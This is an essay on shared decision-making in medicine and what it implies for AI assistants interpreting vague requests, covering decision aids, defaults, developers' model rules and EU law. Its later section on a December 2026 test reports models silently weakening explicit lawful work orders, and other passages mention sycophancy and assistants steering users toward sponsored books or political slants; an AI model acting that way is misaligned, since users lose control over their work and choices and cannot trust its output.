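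In one model of shared decision-making, doctors make a "preference diagnosis", a judgment about what the patient cares about. They should first set aside what they would choose for themselves or a parent, then make a provisional guess from data on what patients with the same illness care about, and correct it in conversation. Most patients can say what matters to them even when they can't choose a treatment. If a patient chooses a treatment that conflicts with her stated priorities, the doctor should point this out.

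Patients choose differently once they know more. In a British trial, 48% of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding had surgery under ordinary care, compared with 38% of those who got a decision aid and an interview about their preferences. In a Toronto trial, a decision aid for patients with angina cut the share who preferred surgery from 75% to 58%.

Mulley and Elwyn had financial or professional ties to organisations that develop decision aids, so they had an interest in finding a problem that such aids could solve. Their definition also assumes that a fully informed patient would make one particular choice. That is Plott's view of preferences, and it may be wrong for decisions people face only once. Susan's regret came from a conversation with one friend. If she had first met someone whose untreated cancer had spread, she might have been glad of the operation.

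### Decision aids

A decision aid is a booklet, video or website that tells patients there is a decision to make, sets out the benefits and harms of each option and helps them work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 participants in a review for Cochrane, a medical evidence organisation. The trials compared aids for 71 decisions with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

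| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, on a 100-point scale | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No detectable difference | 22 |

If, for illustration, 40 of every 100 patients receiving usual care made an informed choice that matched their values, about 70 would do so with a decision aid. The reviewers have only moderate confidence in this result, because just 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it, but high confidence in the other results. Patients were also clearer about their values after using an aid.

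The match between patients' values and their choices is the most interesting result for half-formed intentions, but it is ambiguous. A decision aid asks patients what matters to them while showing them the options, so it may help create the values that their choices then match. It could do that honestly, by giving patients facts to react to. But a high match doesn't show that patients found a preference they already had.

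If silent misdiagnoses are common, informed patients should also regret their choices less often, but they didn't. One possible reason is that patients who never hear about the alternative have nothing to regret. Susan was anxious and sad after her operation, but she felt intense regret only after talking to her friend.

### A default on a form about dying

In an advance directive, people record what care they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. In *Default Options in Advance Directives*, Halpern and colleagues (2013) randomly gave seriously ill patients one of three versions. One had comfort-focused care already selected, one had life-prolonging care already selected, and one made patients choose.

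| Version of the form | Patients who chose comfort |
|---|---|
| Comfort already selected | 77% |
| Nothing selected | 61% |
| Prolonging life already selected | 43% |

Results under the two defaults differed by 34 percentage points, on a choice that matters far more than which pension fund to join. Halpern and colleagues suggest that many patients may not have deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care.

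When the researchers later told patients about the defaults and let them change their answers, few did. The defaults may have swayed only patients who would have been content with either option. But in the choice blindness experiments, people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen continued to prefer it, so keeping an answer is weak evidence that it was right. The trial was small, but unlike most experiments on defaults, it involved patients filling in forms about their own care.

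### Why doctors rarely share decisions

In 1982, an American presidential commission called shared decision-making the appropriate ideal. According to Millenson's *As Shared Decision-Making Ails, AI May Save This Human Interaction* (2025), many doctors still think that saying "Let's do this option, sound OK?" counts as shared decision-making.

Doctors often blame lack of time for not sharing decisions with patients. In the Cochrane review, decision aids that patients used before a consultation didn't make it detectably longer, and aids used during one added a minute and a half. Those figures come from small groups of trials and don't include the second appointment that a patient who wants time to think may need. Elwyn and colleagues consider doctors' attitudes a harder obstacle than practical problems. Millenson cites a review of cancer care that found many doctors see making decisions as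 part of their professional identity.

Some patients don't want to decide. Elwyn and colleagues acknowledge that being offered a choice can unsettle people, that some decline at first, and that patients left to decide alone may feel abandoned. But they argue that patients can have the information without taking all the responsibility for the decision. Mulley and colleagues likewise say that a patient who asks for a recommendation should get one and shouldn't feel inferior for asking.

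The cardiologist Michel Accad thinks that sharing decisions spreads responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable. Dowie (2019) quotes Accad in *Shared decision making is a Preference-sensitive Formative Construct*, but his own complaint is that "shared decision-making" is whatever a given group defines and measures, so two studies of it may measure different things.

Conversations that look like shared decision-making can also be persuasion. *How shared is decision-making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* describes meetings in which cancer specialists discussed cases with the patients present. Option talk made up 78% of what people said, decision talk 17% and team talk 5%. The specialists usually listed only one or two options, and they never explicitly invited patients to join in.

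One cancer clinician interviewed for *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making in Oncology Consultations* said that option talk and decision talk were the same process in practice. If so, the patient may hear the options already arranged around a recommendation. *How parents derive their informed role preferences for end-of-life medical decision-making*, a review of interviews about end-of-life decisions for newborns, found open-ended discussions with no decision proposed beforehand in only two publications. Millenson reports that cancer doctors become less open to sharing a decision when a patient resists their advice.

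### What researchers have tried with AI

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues (2026), in *AI and shared decision-making*, reviewed research published up to June 2025. They give the number of studies as 78 in the results section but 66 in the abstract. Thirty were conceptual papers, only six were experiments, and six reports dealt with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The main risks they identify are poor communication, neglect of patients' preferences and systems designed without patients' help. They are still optimistic about AI, but their optimism is based mostly on argument because so few of the studies were experiments.

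*AI-Supported Shared Decision-Making (AI-SDM)* (As'ad, Faran and Joharji, 2025) proposes a design in which some models predict risks and retrieve guidelines, and a language model turns the results into an explanation that suits the patient. The paper illustrates the design with a hypothetical stroke case but doesn't test it. It also suggests that if a patient is worried about surgery, the system could rearrange the comparison of options to emphasise the alternatives. That would be kind, but it could also turn a first reaction into a decision, when option talk is meant to help people get past their first reactions.

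In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, since superseded, to write four conversations about the patient described by Emanuel and Emanuel, one for each of the four models of the doctor-patient relationship. They suggest that patients could choose the style of conversation they prefer, but warn that a chatbot might reinforce patients' biases or manipulate them.

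Their conversations show how much the doctor's style can affect the recommendation. GPT-4's paternalistic doctor insisted on removing the breast, although Emanuel and Emanuel's paternalistic doctor had recommended keeping it because survival was the same with either treatment. GPT-4's deliberative doctor also recommended keeping it. GPT-4 wrote the patient's lines too, and in the interpretive conversation she says that her children are her priority. Emanuel and Emanuel's case mentions no children, so GPT-4 invented a value that its doctor then respected. With a real patient, a chatbot would have to ask about her values.

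Millenson thinks AI could rescue shared decision-making by giving patients information detailed enough to make doctors take them seriously. The early signs are mixed, and he describes medical students in the Seattle area who bristled at the idea of patients arriving with a treatment recommendation from ChatGPT.

### How far an assistant resembles a doctor

The most important difference is that doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests above their own. They don't always manage it, and Mulley and colleagues warn them against favouring the treatment they specialise in or the one their hospital provides most often. But the duty gives everyone a standard to judge them by. In Emanuel and Emanuel's example, the deliberative doctor tells the patient that he isn't involved in the trial he is recommending.

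Emanuel and Emanuel also mention a fifth model, the instrumental one, in which the doctor pursues some goal unrelated to the patient. Their examples are abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, and they reject the model outright. The Council of Europe suggests it could return in a milder form if hospitals use AI to save money rather than for the patient's good. An assistant that steers people towards sponsors' products would be another mild version.

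Without loyalty, shared decision-making can become a sales method, because a salesman also wants to know what matters most to a customer. In the book experiment, the persuasive assistants were much more likely to claim that a book suited someone's stated tastes if it was sponsored. Dowie distinguishes between advice from whoever provides a service and advice from an independent source, such as a consumer magazine, and an assistant can be either kind of adviser, depending on who pays for it.

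Doctors also need a licence, and patients can sue them, but similar rules for assistants would miss the kind of mistake that matters most for half-formed intentions. Mulley and colleagues point out that doctors get sued for wrong diagnoses but rarely face consequences for misjudging what a patient wanted. A toast about the wrong memory is entirely a mistake of the second kind. The law on informed consent is more relevant. Since the 1972 case *Canterbury v. Spence*, American courts have put more emphasis on a doctor's duty to tell patients what they need to know to choose for themselves. Nobody has a similar duty to tell the brother that his toast could have been about something else.

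Option talk requires a list of options. A doctor can name the main treatments for early breast cancer and give survival figures for each. A decision aid is the same for every patient, so outsiders can check it, and Washington state certifies some of them. An assistant writes a new list for each user, which nobody reviews. It can still do option talk reasonably well for pans or pension funds, where the list can be compared with a catalogue, but not for the brother's memories, which only he has.

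Requests to AI assistants usually have lower stakes than medical decisions, and mistakes are easier to undo. The brother can read a toast aloud, dislike it and ask for another, but a patient can't try out a mastectomy before deciding. For choices like the brother's, trying options may teach people more about what they want than discussing their values, although the first draft will still anchor them.

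A doctor's time is scarce, but an assistant can talk for as long as the user likes, so the user's patience sets the limit. A minute and a half of discussion is a small part of a consultation about surgery but half the length of a three-minute toast, so users may have less patience for it when the task is small.

Emanuel and Emanuel think the informative model may suit a walk-in clinic, where the doctor meets the patient once and can't get to know her values. Many conversations with assistants are also single meetings. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could act more like a family doctor, but only if it remembers things that show what the user values. A question about bicycle tyres shows little. Records of what users accept aren't much better. Mulley and colleagues want data on the choices of well-informed patients, and a user who accepted the only draft he saw was not well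 informed.

The last difference is scale, and the advance directives show why it matters. Suppose half of all hospitals used the form with comfort preselected and half used the form with prolonging life preselected. About 60% of patients would choose comfort, nearly the same as the 61% who chose it with no default. Many patients would still give an answer they wouldn't otherwise have given, but the effects of the defaults would cancel out in the total. If every hospital used the same form, the total would be 77% with comfort preselected or 43% with prolonging life preselected. Doctors with different habits are like the mixture of forms, while an assistant that millions of people consult is closer to a single form. Shared decision-making doesn't address this because it was designed for one patient and one doctor at a time.

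### Which requests need it

Some of the steps carry over to an assistant, depending on the request:

| Request | What carries over |
|---|---|
| "Which of these treatments should I have?" | All three talks, as preparation for seeing a doctor |
| "Should I take the job in another city?" | Asking what matters, pointing out conflicts, and a recommendation if the person wants one |
| "Help me find a present for the kitchen" | A fair comparison of a few options, from an assistant with no stake in the sale |
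| "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" | At most a line saying which story the assistant picked |

The decision about the job most closely resembles a medical one. It is important, hard to reverse and new to the person, and its considerations can't be measured on a common scale. If someone says that family comes first and then leans towards the job 300 miles from their parents, an assistant could mention the conflict, as Mulley and colleagues advise doctors to do. It could also suggest sleeping on the decision. Waiting is the step that assistants are most likely to skip, because they can produce a confident answer in seconds and the person may act on it the same evening.

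An assistant doesn't need shared decision-making to write the toast. The brother would be baffled if it invited him to work as a team and asked about his goals before writing three minutes of affectionate jokes. A bad draft would waste only a minute of his time, and a doctor wouldn't hold a consultation over a choice as minor as the flavour of a cough syrup.

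## Rules for using interpretive authority

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe Carolyn, who runs the food service for a city's schools and finds that she can change what children eat by rearranging the counter. Her friends suggest several policies. She could arrange the food to make the children best off, put it in a random order, try to get the children to pick what they would have picked on their own, or favour the suppliers who offer the biggest bribes. The food has to be arranged somehow, so she will influence the children whatever she does. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that it makes little sense to object to influence as such. They also note that if the order affects what the children pick, there may be nothing they would have picked on their own for her to copy.

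An assistant has little room to avoid influencing a user whose request is half-formed, because it can't ask the user to settle every detail of, for example, a toast.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010 that unavoidable influence differs from influence somebody chooses to exert. A person who deliberately exploits flaws in how others decide gains some control over them, and their choices then partly reflect that person's tactics instead of their own judgment. If Carolyn shuffled the food every morning, the order would still affect the children, but nobody would be deciding what they ate. Thaler and Sunstein's argument therefore shows that the assistant has to tell some story about the sister, but a company needs a further reason to justify a particular story or product.

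### Four standards

A mistake in the toast does the brother little harm, so the standards also need a more serious test. Suppose Nadia, who is 30, has just started a job. She pastes in her employer's list of pension funds and asks, "Which of these should I pick?"

| Fund | What it holds | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mostly bonds | 0.3% |
| B | Shares | 0.3% |
| C | The same shares as B, run by a famous firm | 1.3% |

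If Nadia pays in $300 a month for 35 years and the shares earn 4.3% a year before charges, she will have about $274,000 with B and $222,000 with C. Hardly anyone who understood that would choose C. The choice between A and B is preference-sensitive, because shares usually earn more over long periods but can lose a third of their value in a bad year. She has never owned shares, so she doesn't know how she would feel about such a loss. Suppose also that most new employees choose C because they recognise the name.

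| Standard | Toast | Pension fund |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest reading | Write the usual affectionate toast | Name C |
| Serve the user's considered interest | Any of several stories would do | Name B |
| Keep options open | Write a draft and mention other stories | Pick a fund she can leave without a fee |
| Help the user decide | Ask what he remembers about her | Explain the charges, then ask about losses |

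The first standard gives the assistant the least room to impose its own view. It works well when the user has an answer in mind, as the brother does about length. But it repeats a common mistake in Nadia's case, and it gives thousands of brothers the same story.

A person's considered interest is what they would choose if they had the facts and enough time to think. This standard rules out C. It also seems to favour B over A, since a 30-year-old has decades to recover from a bad year, but that assumes Nadia would stay invested. If she would panic and sell after the first crash, she might do better with A, and the assistant would have to guess which she would do. The standard gives no guidance on the story, because the brother could think for a month and still be happy with several different stories.

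Keeping options open has almost no downside with a toast until the day of the wedding, but with a pension, a temporary choice can become a long-term one without the user noticing. Employees in Carroll and colleagues' study typically took over two years to leave a default savings rate, so a fund that the assistant picked as a temporary measure could hold Nadia's money for years.

Helping people decide is the most respectful approach and demands the most from them, but the assistant still influences their decision. Nadia may answer differently if the assistant asks about "losing a third of your savings" than if it asks about "a temporary fall".

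The standards conflict most sharply if Nadia replies, "I don't want to think about it, just give me the famous one." Under the first standard, the assistant should name C, and under the second, it should name B. Under the fourth, it should tell her that C could cost her about $52,000 and then do as she says. This seems the best response here, because a single sentence protects her from the mistake and leaves her in charge, while she could reasonably refuse a ten-minute conversation about risk.

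No single standard suits both requests, or even every part of Nadia's. The assistant can apply the standard of considered interest to the charges, since informed people would agree about them, and help her decide about risk, since informed people would disagree about that.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers have had to take positions on this, because they train models towards written descriptions of good behaviour. OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec and published a new version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Model Spec's five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency,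 human agency, and care.

According to the comparison of the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI wants GPT to cover the plausible readings of an ambiguous request where it can, and to check with the user if it expects they wouldn't endorse the request on reflection. OpenAI considers a model that follows only the literal words to be of little use in cases the user didn't foresee, and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" to be paternalistic. For example, GPT can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already decided against sending it. In terms of the four standards, OpenAI lets the model use considered interest to decide what to mention, but leaves the user to decide what to do.

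The rule on assumptions is weaker. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes that an earlier version of the spec told models to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. This was a guideline, the lowest level of rule, which a model may drop when the context merely implies that the user would want it to. OpenAI (2025) asked for more care from agents, which should work out which of their actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where necessary. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

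In an older summary, OpenAI asks models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". The current version adds that users may ask GPT to argue from a particular perspective, but GPT shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

Two of the new instructions are in tension. OpenAI wants the model to be transparent, but by Mowshowitz's account it also wants GPT to work what it knows about a user into its answers silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but it also means that if the model included the bicycle in the toast because of an old question about bicycle tyres, the brother probably won't find out. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases like the brother's. OpenAI advises considering how the user would respond to more information,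 but the brother would respond well to almost any true and affectionate story.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January, sets out the company's rules for how Claude should interpret requests. Claude should read them neither too literally nor too liberally. Besides the immediate request, it should consider the user's deeper aims, the unstated standards an answer should meet, the user's right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing. It should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

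This gives considered interest more weight than OpenAI does. It also applies to dependence on the assistant, which is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. The brother presumably would, since he wants a toast and doesn't want to become a speechwriter. But the influence can also produce the later endorsement, as it did with Bob, the conspiracy theorist.

Claude may influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Askell and colleagues add that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset when they found out. The assistants that talked down unsponsored books would fail this test. The bicycle story passes, because few people would be upset to learn that their assistant often writes about bicycles.

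Askell and colleagues at Anthropic want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views. Because Claude talks with so many people, its views could affect society far more than one person's would. This guidance covers opinions better than it covers defaults, such as a preference for stories about bicycles, which isn't a view and wouldn't be noticeable in any single conversation.

The web edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude might not always behave as the document describes. It covers only general-access models because some specialised models don't fully fit it. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has similarly acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec.

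### Instructions that models change without saying so

A December 2026 test suggests how far models' behaviour can depart from the rules. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful work orders from businesses, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a staff policy. He counted how often a model weakened or altered an instruction without saying so.

| Model | Share of orders silently changed |
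|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claudes | 5.8% |

The two Claude models had their highest rates in legal work, at 70.8% combined, compared with 19.9% for the other models. This is close to the opposite of what Anthropic has written. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to object to a task or decline part of it, but they want it to do so openly and never to present a diluted version as the full work.

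AlShikh co-founded Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, so he has a commercial interest in the result. The figures also depend on what counts as weakening an instruction. A lawyer might see an added exception as either a betrayal of the client's terms or ordinary drafting. When AlShikh challenged Claude over 65 of the changes, it said it had substituted its own judgment in 75.4% of them. This is weak support because models often agree with users who accuse them.

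These orders were explicit, so the businesses could compare the draft with what they had asked for. The brother is in a worse position because he asked for almost nothing.

### Microsoft's guidelines and draft code

Microsoft published 18 guidelines for designing AI products in 2019, before assistants could write whole speeches. Under one of them, a system that is uncertain about a user's goals should either resolve the ambiguity, for example by asking, or "gracefully degrade" its services, which means doing less. Another is to let users signal their preferences as they work. An assistant that followed the first guideline might give the brother an outline of his toast with a gap where the story goes.

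This rule comes closest to keeping options open. It depends on the system recognising its own uncertainty, and the models in *Knowing but Not Showing* rarely asked for clarification, even when they could recognise a question as ambiguous. It also treats the uncertainty as being about the user's goals, as if the user had already formed them.

In September 2026 Microsoft released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document, centred on human control, that is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. That ranking would protect Nadia if she had told an agent not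 to move her money, because her instruction would take priority over the agent's task. But it doesn't determine which fund to suggest, because she hasn't given an instruction that the suggestion could break.

### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI systems only if they meet all of several conditions. The system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These must be intended to seriously distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must then take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the largest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

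The persuasive bookselling assistants would probably meet the first three conditions, but buying a $7.40 thriller is not significant harm. The ban also covers harm to a group, so a regulator might try to add up many small losses. A financial adviser's assistant that talked thousands of clients like Nadia into fund C would be a much easier case, since each could lose about $52,000. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising that complies with the law isn't manipulative in itself.

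The third condition is hard to apply to half-formed intentions, because nobody can say which story the brother would otherwise have told. A regulator could still compare groups, as Salvi and colleagues did, and show that steering changed many people's decisions, even if it couldn't identify which people were affected.

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, regardless of how much harm results. But the law defines a platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. A private conversation with an assistant doesn't easily fit that definition, though an assistant built into a marketplace might. EU consumer law is more useful against hidden sponsors, because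 it always treats undisclosed paid rankings in search results as unfair. A shop's assistant could comply by labeling the paid results.

In July 2025, President Trump ordered rules on ideological neutrality for language models that federal agencies buy, and guidance followed that December. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* quotes the key sentence, which tells developers not to build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The post reads this as encouragement to infer what users want and give it to them, but a developer could equally comply by waiting for the user to ask.

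The worry about assistants inferring what users want is sound, because people who ask political questions are often still making up their minds. The post describes a hypothetical user who asks whether the government should restrict gender-affirming care for minors. The assistant finds signs of sympathy for trans people in the user's history and gives the best case for one side, without mentioning evidence that might complicate it. The post cites as a precedent an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it would rely less on short-term feedback and inferred intent.

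The post's author would instead let users pick a perspective from a menu, and built a rough version that gives a neutral answer first and partisan ones on request. An assistant could also show several perspectives side by side, which adds reading, or ask users to choose one before they start, which would bother people whose questions are mostly not political. Someone also has to decide which perspectives go on the menu. In research the author did with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers most. That supports a neutral default, which is also the effect of OpenAI's rule against inferring a slant. The author discloses consulting income from Meta, which has its own assistant.

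### Which assumptions to state

Neither the law nor the developers' documents tell an assistant which of its 20 assumptions to mention. A rough test is

value of stating an assumption = p × m × L

where p is the chance that the user would choose differently if they noticed the detail, m is the chance that they would miss it on their own, and L is what they lose by missing it. The numbers below are invented:

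| Detail | p | m | L | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting in the toast | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Length of the toast | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Story in the toast | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Charges on fund C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 540 |

If reading an extra line reduces the value to the user by 0.5, the assistant should mention only the story and the charges. Length matters to the brother, but he can see it for himself.

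Disclosure may be more useful when it is specific. Warnings about biased writing assistants and "Sponsored" labels had little effect, but they were less specific than "I left out fund B, which holds the same shares and charges less," which Nadia can act on.

The closest evidence is less encouraging, since few of Halpern and colleagues' patients changed their answers after learning about the default. Stating an assumption probably helps most when the user already has a view or can recognise an obvious mistake. If the draft itself shapes the brother's preference, he may read "I used the bicycle story" and feel no urge to change it, so a company shouldn't treat his silence as consent.

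Stating an assumption also helps little unless the user can easily change it. With a toast, the assistant can name two other stories in the same line, so the brother can ask for one of them instead. An agent should state its assumption before it acts, since Nadia can't do much with a note that arrives after the transfer. For recurring choices, the assistant could save the assumption in a settings page or instruction file that the user can edit. In Zhu and colleagues' test, coding agents followed a rule in such a file every time.

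Sponsorship requires a stricter rule than disclosure. It is safer to keep sponsors' payments from influencing the system that writes the recommendation, as OpenAI says it does with ChatGPT's answers.

Someone has to check whether sponsorship changes what the assistant recommends. An auditor with access to the system could send the same half-formed request many times, with and without the sponsors' names in the model's instructions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 27% in how often the assistant recommends a sponsor, the auditor would need about 570 answers with the names and 570 without. Recruiting that many shoppers is expensive, but a computer can collect the answers in an afternoon. The same test, run without sponsors, would show how often the assistant tells the bicycle story, and the company could then decide whether too many brothers are being given it.

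Such an audit measures what assistants recommend. Their effect on people takes longer to see, and only the companies hold the conversations that would show it. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), a summary of the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, reports that the potential for disempowerment appears to be increasing. Outsiders know about that trend because Anthropic chose to look for it and publish its findings.
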